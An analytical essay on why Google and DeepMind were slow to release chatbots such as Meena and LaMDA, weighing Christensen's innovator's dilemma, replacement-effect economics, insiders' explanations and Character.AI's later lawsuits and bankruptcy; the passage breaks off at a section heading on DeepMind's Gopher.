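# The innovator's dilemma and the slow release of AI models by incumbent labs

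## The innovator's dilemma and its rival explanations

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost every large language model since. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google and its lab DeepMind went on to build capable ones, but the first chatbot to reach a mass public was ChatGPT, released in November 2022 by OpenAI, a far smaller company with no search engine to protect. Google had the technology but had not deployed it to the public. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the lab, whether through a public product, a paid interface for programmers or access for a limited group.

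One well-known explanation comes from business theory. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in the 1990s that well-run companies fail at some new technologies because they do what good management asks of them: they serve their best customers and put their money where the margins are. Christensen called this the innovator's dilemma. On this account Google kept its chatbots back because its search business made that the sensible choice. Google itself pointed to safety and to the quality of the product. Weighing the two takes some care with the theory, because it comes in two versions that disagree about why incumbents wait, and because its record under test is mixed. (An incumbent is a firm with an established, profitable product in the market that a new technology may change. An entrant has no such product to lose.)

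### The disk-drive makers

The evidence in Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) came first from hard disk drives, where companies and technologies turned over fast enough for a researcher to follow several generations in twenty years. Christensen collected the specifications of every drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994 and worked out which firms had led and which had lagged with each new technology. He found that established firms led every change of one sort and entrants led every change of another, although he had expected to find that leading firms fell because the technology moved too fast for them.

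The first sort of innovation, which he called sustaining, gives a firm's existing customers more of what they already want, and it can be very hard to pull off. The incumbents had the will and the technical skill to do it. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, which let them pack more data onto a disk. Of the about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to start out with thin-film heads, and all four failed commercially.

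Disruptive innovations looked trivial by comparison. They were smaller drives, mostly built from off-the-shelf parts, and they were worse by the standards of the customers who bought most drives. Christensen's figures for 1981 set the 8-inch drive, then standard in minicomputers, beside the new 5.25-inch drive:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
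| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputer makers judged drives by the measures in the first three rows, so they had no reason to want the smaller one. Makers of desktop personal computers cared about the last two rows because they needed a light drive that buyers could afford.

An incumbent can get into trouble by asking its best customers what they want. Seagate was an entrant when it introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980. By early 1985 it was the incumbent, and its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. Its marketers showed them to existing customers, including IBM. Those customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the prototype held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The programme manager lowered his sales forecast. Seagate's executives reckoned that the same engineering effort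 would bring in more revenue from 5.25-inch drives, which had a larger market, so they cancelled the project. Each step was reasonable, and Christensen grants that the executives read their own market very accurately.

They missed a market that barely existed. Conner Peripherals, a spinoff of Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mainly for portable and compact desktop computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Such markets are hard to foresee. The first makers of 5.25-inch drives had found their market by trial and error, selling to whoever would buy. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

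In the last stage, the entrant's product improves until the incumbent's own customers can use it. Between 1978 and 1980, several entrants launched 8-inch drives holding 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400, so the entrants sold to minicomputer makers instead. They then raised capacity by more than 40 per cent a year, while the capacity a typical mainframe needed grew by 15 per cent. At those rates, drives that started at 40 megabytes would meet a requirement that started at 300 in about ten years, and would satisfy buyers of the cheaper mainframes well before that. Christensen dates the entrants' move into the low end of the mainframe market to the mid-1980s. Two-thirds of the companies making the older 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model. The others did so about two years after the entrants, and every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry.

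A smaller drive was not always disruptive, because an established firm's existing customers sometimes wanted it. When the entrant Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989, Conner's existing customers, who made laptops, wanted one. Conner announced its own in early 1990 and had 95 per cent of the market by the end of the year. Prairietek declared bankruptcy in 1991. Whether a technology is disruptive therefore depends on the particular firm's customers, and the same firm can be quick with one new product and slow with the next. The theory does not explain why a company would be slow with everything.

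Christensen, Raynor and McDonald later complained in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* that people had widely misunderstood the theory's core concepts. As the World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016) summarizes the theory, the entrant starts either at the bottom of the market, which the incumbent neglects for more profitable customers, or in a new market that the incumbent has failed to notice. A product can threaten a large company without starting in either place, and it is not obvious which description, if any, fits a chatbot.

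### What an incumbent stands to gain

Seagate's executives waited because they misjudged where the market would go. In an older economic argument, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962, the incumbent foresees the market correctly and still waits. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it can earn if it invests in the new technology minus the profit it would earn if it did not. An incumbent already has a profit, so part of what the new product earns only replaces what the old one used to earn. Economists call this the replacement effect. Cannibalisation refers to the sales or profits that a new product takes from the same firm's old one. An entrant has no existing profit to replace, so all of its new profit is gain.

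Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its old product, and somebody could launch a new product that competes with it. The yearly profits (the numbers are invented) depend on who does so:

| Who launches | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 120 | 0 |
| The entrant | 40 | 50 |

An incumbent that expects no rival compares the first two rows and finds a gain of 120 − 100 = 20. The entrant would otherwise earn nothing, so it gains 50. If launching the product costs the equivalent of 30 a year, only the entrant goes ahead.

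In 1982, Richard Gilbert (who later wrote the survey) and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion. An incumbent that faces entry cannot stay in the first row, because if it holds back, the entrant will launch. It must therefore compare the second row with the third, and it gains 120 − 40 = 80 by moving first. The entrant would gain only 50, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive and will outspend the entrant to get the patent. In general, if M is the incumbent's profit when it owns both products, and I and E are the incumbent's and entrant's profits when they compete, the incumbent gains M − I from moving first and the entrant gains E. The incumbent therefore has the stronger incentive whenever M > I + E. This usually holds, because a single owner of both products does not undercut itself on price.

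The two calculations differ only in what the incumbent believes a rival will do. Its product, costs and motives stay the same. A firm can therefore hold back a finished product for years and then rush it out within weeks of a competitor's launch, and both decisions follow from the same table. A sudden reversal does not by itself prove that the earlier caution was insincere or that the firm had been inattentive.

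Both results rest on strong assumptions. Arrow assumed a monopolist with no competition, an invention that lowers the cost of making an existing product, and a perfect, permanent right for the inventor. Gilbert warns that no general conclusion carries over to new products. A monopolist that sells the old and new versions side by side can charge different customers different prices, which raises its gain from innovating, and competing firms with distinctive products also have some existing profit that a new product would replace. The assumption of exclusive rights fits language models badly, since Google had published the transformer and other labs built on it. Gilbert notes that without such rights, being first is profitable to the extent that secrecy gives the inventor a head start, or if the firm is so dominant that it can ignore its rivals.

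Gilbert and Newbery's argument also met objections. It assumed that a firm that spends enough on invention is sure to succeed. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, built a model in which success is uncertain. The replacement effect then regains some of its force, because rivals may take years to succeed, and the incumbent would only end its existing profit sooner by succeeding first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, traced the result to an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. Once firms can trade patents, an entrant that develops the technology more efficiently always wins the race. In the model of *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant that chooses well between entering early and waiting can delay the incumbent's switch to the new technology or prevent it altogether.

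Theory alone cannot predict whether an incumbent will be slow, because that depends on how much of its existing profit is at stake, how close its rivals are, and what it costs each side to launch.

### How the theory has fared under test

Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, compared these forces in the disk-drive industry that Christensen had studied. The published version of his paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), attributes at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants to cannibalisation. An earlier draft with the same title (Igami 2013) describes his method. He studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. From prices and sales, he estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how much a new drive reduces sales of the old one. He used these estimates to infer production costs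 and the profit a firm would earn against any given number of competitors. He then estimated the launch costs that would best explain when firms adopted the new drive, entered the industry or left it, assuming that they all looked ahead and took one another's moves into account.

Igami used the model to rerun the industry's history with one factor changed at a time. He measured the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference in the share of each group that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period. With every motive present, the gap was 10.32 percentage points. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and one free to launch new ones, and the gap fell by about half, to 5.27 points. To remove the pre-emption motive Gilbert and Newbery described, he had firms ignore the effect of their own moves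 on their rivals, and the gap widened to 16.45 points. When he gave incumbents and entrants the same launch costs, it grew to 51.73 points, because incumbents in the real industry had a large cost advantage (1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units). Incumbents were therefore late despite their lower launch costs and a strong reason to pre-empt.

The simulations also produced something close to a rush to adopt the new drives just before demand took off. The modelled yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt peaked at 37 per cent in 1988, then dropped to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were already making the new drive, so an incumbent that had not yet adopted it did better to stay out.

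Igami's result supports the innovator's dilemma as a fact about timing but conflicts with Christensen's explanation of it. Christensen doubted that cannibalisation was the main cause. Conner's drives went mostly into new kinds of machine, so Seagate might have launched early without losing many sales. He thought the fear of cannibalisation became self-fulfilling only for firms that waited until the new drive competed in their home market. Igami suggests that much of what researchers had taken for organisational inertia may be the effect of cannibalisation. His method favours that reading to some extent, because his model assumes that every firm calculates correctly and so would have to record executives' misreading of a market as a cost or an incentive. The incumbents' cost advantage is also less clear than it appears, since the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry,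 and Igami allows that entrants may have been better at innovation itself.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked a broader question, namely how often Christensen's whole story comes true. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* they took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented as examples in two books, and consulted experts on each one, 79 experts in all according to the Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*. To avoid leading their witnesses, they did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They looked for four elements:

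- In 53 cases the incumbents had been improving their products along a steady path.
- In 17 the improvements had gone beyond what customers needed.
- In 47 the incumbents were able to respond to the new product and failed to.
- In 48 the incumbents floundered as a result.

Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, had all four elements. In some cases, the experts doubted the third element because the incumbent had little freedom to respond. Christensen and Raynor had suggested that national postal services could have defended themselves against companies such as AOL by offering email, but an expert pointed out that the people running post offices had little control over their prices or labour practices. Accreditation rules similarly limited how many hours of online teaching American law schools could offer. A firm that has no choice about how to respond does not face an innovator's dilemma.

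How damaging the count is depends on how strictly one reads the theory. A reply in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) called the second element a sideshow, since a firm can serve its customers exactly as well as they need and still get into trouble. On this view, the first element only selects the cases to which the theory applies, so a fair test would count how many of those 53 ended in real failure, not just floundering. The four totals imply only that between 24 and 48 of the 53 at least floundered. One of the study's two authors answered in the comments that overshooting is what gives the entrant its opportunity in Christensen's own account, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases themselves. The second point is hard to answer, because a theory ought to do better than this on its own examples. Even so, King and Baatartogtokh recommended keeping the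 theory's best parts rather than discarding it.

Christensen's forecasts are another reason for caution. His 1997 book described the 1.8-inch drive as the next disruption, in a market that entrants already dominated, and he and Joseph Bower had earlier suggested that companies that stuck to 2.5-inch drives would lose to new competitors. King and Baatartogtokh report that manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives, while the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominate. Incumbents are sometimes right to ignore an inferior product. Histories of disruption tend to leave those cases out, which makes the incumbents who were wrong look more foolish than they were.

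The best-known attack came from Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, in the *New Yorker* in June 2014. She re-examined each of Christensen's original cases, which Slate (2014) judged the most substantive part of her article. She noted that Seagate, a supposed victim of disruption, was still a leader in disk drives. She blamed US Steel's troubles in the 1980s on strikes rather than on small, cheap "minimills", and noted that it remained the country's largest steelmaker. Christensen replied angrily in an interview that Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* quotes at length. He agreed that people had overused the word "disruption", but said he had dealt with every one of her points in later work. On steel, he answered that disruption was a process rather than an event, and that US Steel now made sheet for the top of the market and had lost everything below it.

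That answer makes the theory hard to refute, because a company can lead its industry decades later and still count as disrupted on the grounds that the process has not finished. But Lepore's examples mainly concern whether incumbents fail, and there is better evidence for the narrower claim that they are late. Christensen and Igami both found that established drive makers were about two years behind, and Seagate, though it survived, did cancel a working prototype. Lateness is the part of the theory that matters for an AI lab that had a chatbot and did not release it. However, the evidence comes from one hardware industry, where a bad product meant a lost order and seldom endangered anyone else.

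### Other reasons an AI lab might wait

If an AI company delays releases to avoid cannibalising its own products, we would expect it to recognise the technology's value and keep spending on it, hold back products that compete with its main source of profit while releasing others freely, and speed up when a rival is about to launch. If the company is instead a captive of its customers, as Christensen described, we would expect it to underrate the technology and to underfund and understaff it. There are at least six other explanations, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

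- External harm: the lab fears damage to people other than itself, such as fraud or help with making weapons. It should then hold back dangerous models whether or not they compete with anything it sells, and prefer a staged release, in which access widens step by step while the lab watches for problems.
- Reputational risk: the lab fears the loss to itself when its product errs or offends in public. A famous company should then wait longer than an unknown one with the same model, attach labels such as "experiment" to what it does release, and relax once the public has become used to a rival's mistakes.
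- Poor product quality: the model is not yet good enough to be useful. Internal tests should show the faults, and release should follow an improvement in the model, whatever competitors are doing.
- Running cost: each answer costs more to produce than it earns. One would expect smaller models, waiting lists, usage limits or subscriptions, and a wider release once the cost per answer falls.
- Slow bureaucracy: too many people can say no. Delay should then show up across the company, in harmless and profitable products too, and shrink when top management takes personal charge.
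- Failure to see the value: nobody in authority thinks the public wants the thing. The project should get few resources, and a rival's success should come as a surprise to the company's own leaders.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a company may weigh them together when deciding on a release. They can also be hard to tell apart. Reputational risk is a commercial motive, but a company acting on it will talk about safety and do much of what a company worried about external harm would do. A large incumbent has more reputation to lose than a start-up and a bigger business to cannibalise, so its longer wait before release fits both explanations.

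Nearly all of these explanations are consistent with a company reversing course after a competitor's launch, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company was worried about cannibalisation, the reversal follows from the table of profits above. The company might also reverse because the rival has shown that the public forgives errors, or has revealed demand that nobody inside the company suspected. Even a lab that cares only about external harm might change course if it concludes that the harm will now happen whatever it does. How the same company treats a model that competes with none of its products is more informative, because cannibalisation gives it no reason to hold that model back, while the fear of external harm still might.

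## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020–2022

Google's chatbot began in about 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. It went through two versions, Meena and LaMDA, and Google opened neither to general use before ChatGPT appeared. The fullest history is a March 2023 article by Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal*, which also ran on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google's researchers published a long paper with test results for each version, so outsiders can check the company's later explanations against what the systems could do at the time.

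### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes Meena, a chatbot built to test whether a single large neural network could converse on any subject without the hand-built components that earlier chatbots relied on. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations, only to predict what the next person would write.

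To evaluate Meena, the researchers paid crowdworkers to chat with it and judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. The second criterion was meant to catch evasive replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time, but none of its replies were specific. The final score is the average of the two percentages. People talking to each other scored 86 per cent, Meena scored 79, and the best of the other chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56.

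People gave higher ratings to versions of Meena that predicted text better, and the two measures were closely correlated (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The researchers suggested that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot up to the human score. So by early 2020, at least some people at Google had good evidence that the approach would keep improving.

Meena could be funny. It told one user that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard". The basic version also repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. When one user accused it of lying, it replied again and again that it would love to go to Japan. The researchers added a rule that removed most of these repetitions.

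The paper has much less on factual accuracy and safety, which later became Google's reasons for waiting. Raters were supposed to mark false statements as not making sense, but the fixed set of test conversations left out factual questions (how fast is a cheetah?) and simple arithmetic. The researchers removed offensive messages from the training data and filtered Meena's replies to catch toxic ones. They did not report how often toxic replies occurred or how many the filter missed, so readers could not tell from the paper whether Meena was safe to release.

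### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, later joined De Freitas's project, and the team renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Google showed it publicly in May 2021. The technical paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), followed in January 2022 and described a model with up to 137 billion parameters and a training set of 1.56 trillion words. The model had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena, and its training set had nearly 40 times as many words.

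The larger change was what they did after this first round of training. They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples that people had labelled, and used it to check its own work:

1. LaMDA writes several candidate replies.
2. It estimates how safe each one is and discards those below a threshold.
3. It ranks the rest by quality, with good sense counting three times as much as being specific or being interesting.
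4. It sends queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrites the reply to fit what comes back.

In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft included the plausible-sounding claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró had been active since 1918, but Gascoigne did not hold her first solo exhibitions until the early 1970s. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement and a link to a gallery's website.

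The largest tuned model gave these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Replies that make sense in context | 92.3% |
| Groundedness | Replies with factual claims that a known source supports, out of all replies with factual claims | 73.2% |
| Citation accuracy | Replies that link to a source when they need one | 65% |
| Safety | Replies that break none of Google's safety objectives, in conversations where people tried to provoke it | Much better after tuning, but still far below crowdworkers |

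Raters could find no source for more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies. This is not an error rate, because some of those replies may have been true and a sourced reply can still be wrong. It is still a poor figure for a company whose main product helps people find correct answers. Tuning improved the model's safety, but making it bigger did little, because a model that learns to imitate its training text also imitates the unsafe parts.

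The team also tested LaMDA playing specific roles. After a one-line greeting introducing itself as Mount Everest, it stayed in character in 91 per cent of its messages. Crowdworkers found 65 per cent of the messages helpful, but about 30 per cent contained facts that they could not trace to a source. As a music recommender, it failed to recommend any music in about 9 per cent of replies and gave a broken link in about 7 per cent.

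Whether LaMDA met a reasonable standard of quality depended on what Google meant to sell. It was much closer to ready as something to chat with for fun than as a source of facts, for which it was not ready. Its replies beat the crowdworkers' on how interesting they were, though Thoppilan and colleagues thought this a weak standard because nobody had paid the crowdworkers to be interesting. They called their work a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions fit for production. They also warned that most of their testers could find common faults but not rare ones, which is a serious gap for a system that would talk to millions of people.

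### Requests and refusals

The team that built Meena wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, an early language model. It gave the model to researchers but at first kept it from the public, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told Kruppa and Schechner that the leaders said Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

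De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking Google to share the chatbot, first with outside researchers and later in a public demo. From 2020 they also looked for ways to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month on phones and home speakers. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives did not approve a public demo.

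In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference. The audience saw two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their own company, Character Technologies, that November.

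Google then made a small release. It launched AI Test Kitchen, an app based on LaMDA, at its May 2022 conference, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The app limited the model to a few set activities, as in a staged release, and its name suggested that users should expect mistakes, which suits a company worried about its reputation.

Google may have considered a bigger release for the same event. The company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine said that Google had planned to release a version of LaMDA but dropped the plan once his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. He is the only named source for this, and his account gives his own concerns a large role. Google maintained that those concerns had no merit.

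The review process behind these decisions is hard to reconstruct. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google adopted seven AI principles, one of which was to build and test its systems for safety. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons, which he did not specify. Kruppa and Schechner attribute the refusals to "executives" or "leadership" and do not identify a committee or an official with the power to block a launch.

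Their account at least makes slow bureaucracy less likely as the main explanation, because the delay continued after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became personally involved. By the end of 2021, he had presented LaMDA on stage and knew that its builders might leave, but he still would not commit to a release.

Current and former employees told the reporters that years of controversy had made executives wary that a public demo could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. Some employees had been uneasy since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to express support for Hitler. In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of systems like LaMDA and then complaining about it to colleagues.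 Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. If Gebru's account is right, it suggests that Google was concerned about its reputation, since a company worried mainly about harm to the public would have less reason to want such a paper withdrawn. The dispute provides little evidence about Google's motives if the company's account is right.

### The insiders' explanations

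Several people close to these decisions have since explained them in public. Nemade spoke to a columnist for TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, published shortly after ChatGPT's launch. John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, spoke at a technology conference covered in SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023). Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave his account in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Stanford eCorner, 2025). Pichai gave his on a podcast summarised by PPC Land.

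| Date | Speaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Nemade, former LaMDA product manager | Google thinks hard about damage to its reputation and leans towards caution |
| February 2023 | Hennessy, chairman of Alphabet | Nobody wants to release a system that says wrong or toxic things |
| December 2025 | Brin, co-founder and board member | Google underinvested, and was "too scared" because chatbots "say dumb things" |
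| April 2026 | Pichai, chief executive | The internal LaMDA was "a lot more toxic", and Google had a higher bar for quality |

Nemade's explanation is about reputational risk. He had left the project by then and had no obvious need to defend the company. But he left in 2020, so he is a better witness to the refusal over Meena than to what happened in 2022.

Hennessy's remark covers more than one motive. Wrong answers are a matter of product quality, while toxic ones could hurt the company, the user or both. He also said that the industry should be more careful about the situation it creates in civil society, which is a concern about harm beyond the company and its users. But he was speaking less than a week after Google had stumbled in introducing Bard, its reply to ChatGPT, and his explanation made Google's lateness look responsible while casting doubt on a rival's product. SiliconANGLE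 also raised the possibility of bias, though it thought Hennessy's record as a computer scientist made his view worth hearing. Google was already relaxing the standard he described. It said at about that time that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect, because there was so much excitement.

Brin's account is the least flattering to Google. He said that the company "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough when it published the paper in 2017, and by not necessarily investing in the computing power to scale it up. This supports the view that Google's leaders failed to see the value of what they had, and it is closer to Christensen's theory than to Arrow's. The fear of chatbots that "say dumb things" sounds more like fear of embarrassment than of hurting anyone. An admission of error usually deserves extra weight, but this one was fairly easy to make, because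 Brin had returned to work on Google's AI and could describe the company as having recovered. In the same answer, he credited its long investment in chips, data centres and research for its place at the forefront.

Pichai has more at stake, since the decisions were ultimately his. His account lets Google claim the invention (he said it had "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT") and attributes the delay to high standards. The LaMDA paper partly supports him. It reports that making the untuned model larger did not fix its safety problem, and that even the tuned model remained well short of human performance. But the paper also makes toxicity a weaker reason for the later part of the delay. By January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, the researchers had found that a modest amount of labelled data improved safety considerably. Pichai did not say which internal version he had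 in mind, and neither he nor the paper offers a direct comparison with ChatGPT.

He also objected that people misunderstand the history, because Google put transformers to work in its search engine straight away. Two models, BERT and MUM, produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period. This is a good defence against the charge that Google ignored its own invention, but it does little to rule out the innovator's dilemma, because better search results are a sustaining innovation, the sort that incumbents adopt readily. Google's quick adoption of BERT and MUM may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that they worked behind the search results and did not chat with users, so they carried less risk of offending anyone.

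Hennessy, Brin and Pichai did not give protecting search advertising as a reason in these remarks, but others brought it up immediately. The column in TheWrap pointed out that Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. It quoted Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, who cited Christensen's book by name and argued that Google does not really want to answer every question outright, because people would then have less need to return. Levie had no inside knowledge, but the employees who spoke to Kruppa and Schechner did, and they mentioned the advertising business as well as reputation.

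The silence of Google's leaders about search revenue proves little. At the 2023 antitrust trial over Google's search business, executives testified that the company had been slow to release chatbots because the technology was dangerous, while the Justice Department argued that it had held back for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). Saying publicly that search revenue had played a part would have helped the Justice Department's case, so we should expect Google's leaders to talk about toxicity and quality whether or not those were the main reasons.

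Lemoine told TheWrap's columnist that if ChatGPT or another product ever became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet" and release LaMDA, a prediction that has held up. Such a reversal is equally consistent with both explanations for the delay, cannibalisation and reputational risk. The same column argued that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have received and make the public more sceptical of chatbots, so a later release by Google would carry less risk.

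### What became of Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer released their own chatbot service, Character.AI, in 2022. It let users create and talk to characters, including famous figures such as Socrates and stock types such as a psychologist. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

The engineers' move to a start-up comes close to a natural experiment, because they used similar technology there and released a product the following year. Google's explanation that the technology was not good enough is therefore too broad. It may not have been good enough for Google's purposes, but it was good enough for a service where invention is part of the appeal. The comparison cannot show whether concern for its reputation or its search revenue kept Google from launching an entertainment product of its own, because a start-up has little of either to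 lose.

Character.AI attracted millions of users. In 2024 Google hired away its founders and licensed its technology. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) called the deal a unique route to acquiring the company, and AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts the licence fee at $2.7 billion. Two years after ChatGPT, Google was paying to bring back people it had lost by refusing to release their work. This fits Brin's admission that Google had undervalued the technology better than it fits Pichai's account that Google had sensibly set a high bar for release.

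The service also drew very young users. State attorneys general say that it holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a mental breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the site's characters. Several lawsuits accused the platform of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Character.AI settled multiple cases in 2026, which leaves open whether a court would have held the company responsible.

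On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, an American bankruptcy procedure that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A buyer has since won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the intellectual property. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Both deals still need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

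Google's reviewers said that the chatbot was unsafe, its builders released one anyway, and children came to harm. The deaths are serious evidence that this kind of product can hurt people outside the company. But they also show why external harm and commercial risk are hard to separate, because harm to users also led to lawsuits and regulatory trouble for the company. A cautious executive in 2021 could have feared either one and made the same decision.

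The bankruptcy itself is weaker evidence. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, then potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reads the documents mainly as the record of a business that spent its cash quickly. The company had also lost its founders to Google two years earlier. If the failure supports any explanation for Google's delay, it may be the cost of running a chatbot, which none of the four insiders mentioned. A chatbot with tens of millions of accounts could not cover its costs even in 2026, and Google would have been offering one to a far larger audience when the technology was newer.

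Another reason to doubt that the deaths prove the reviewers right is that Google's stated objections to its chatbots concerned toxic language, unfairness and false statements, whereas the Setzer case involved a boy's attachment to a character he had come to love through conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues, including De Freitas and Shazeer, had acknowledged in 2022 that their safety measure did not capture slow harms of this sort, such as a user becoming dependent on the system. A version of LaMDA could have passed every test in that paper and still posed the same danger to a lonely teenager. Google's refusal to release the chatbot would have prevented such harm by keeping it from the public altogether, even though the company's tests had not identified the risk.

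## DeepMind's language models, 2020–2025

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, was also building language models while LaMDA's builders were asking for a launch, and it too kept its models from the public. DeepMind ran no search engine and sold no advertising, so its managers had no product of their own to cannibalise. Its parent company did both, so how the lab's delays bear on the innovator's dilemma depends on who decided to delay.

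### A lab inside Alphabet

Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could learn to solve humanity's hardest problems in any field. Google bought the company for about $500 million, according to a January 2023 profile of Hassabis in TIME. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis said that Google, unlike Facebook, was happy to accept DeepMind's ethical red lines. The founders also expected Google's wealth to pay for talent and computing power they could not otherwise afford.

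DeepMind did not need outside customers. Its British filings for the five years to 2024 show more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all from other parts of Google that used its technology. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. With its funding secure, DeepMind had little need to launch anything. Its only customer was Google, the incumbent, and Christensen argued that firms become captives of their best customers.

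Hassabis tried to get out of this arrangement. He and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years unsuccessfully pressing Google to let it go. In 2021 Alphabet ended long-running talks about a separate legal structure that would have kept any single corporation from controlling DeepMind's AI.

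DeepMind had its own ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. The committee referred disagreements to DeepMind's executives for a final decision. When TIME asked what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet's, Ibrahim said, "We haven't had that issue yet." Her answer leaves unclear who could approve or block a consumer product. Unlike LaMDA's builders, DeepMind's leaders are not known to have asked for a launch and been refused.

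### Gopher

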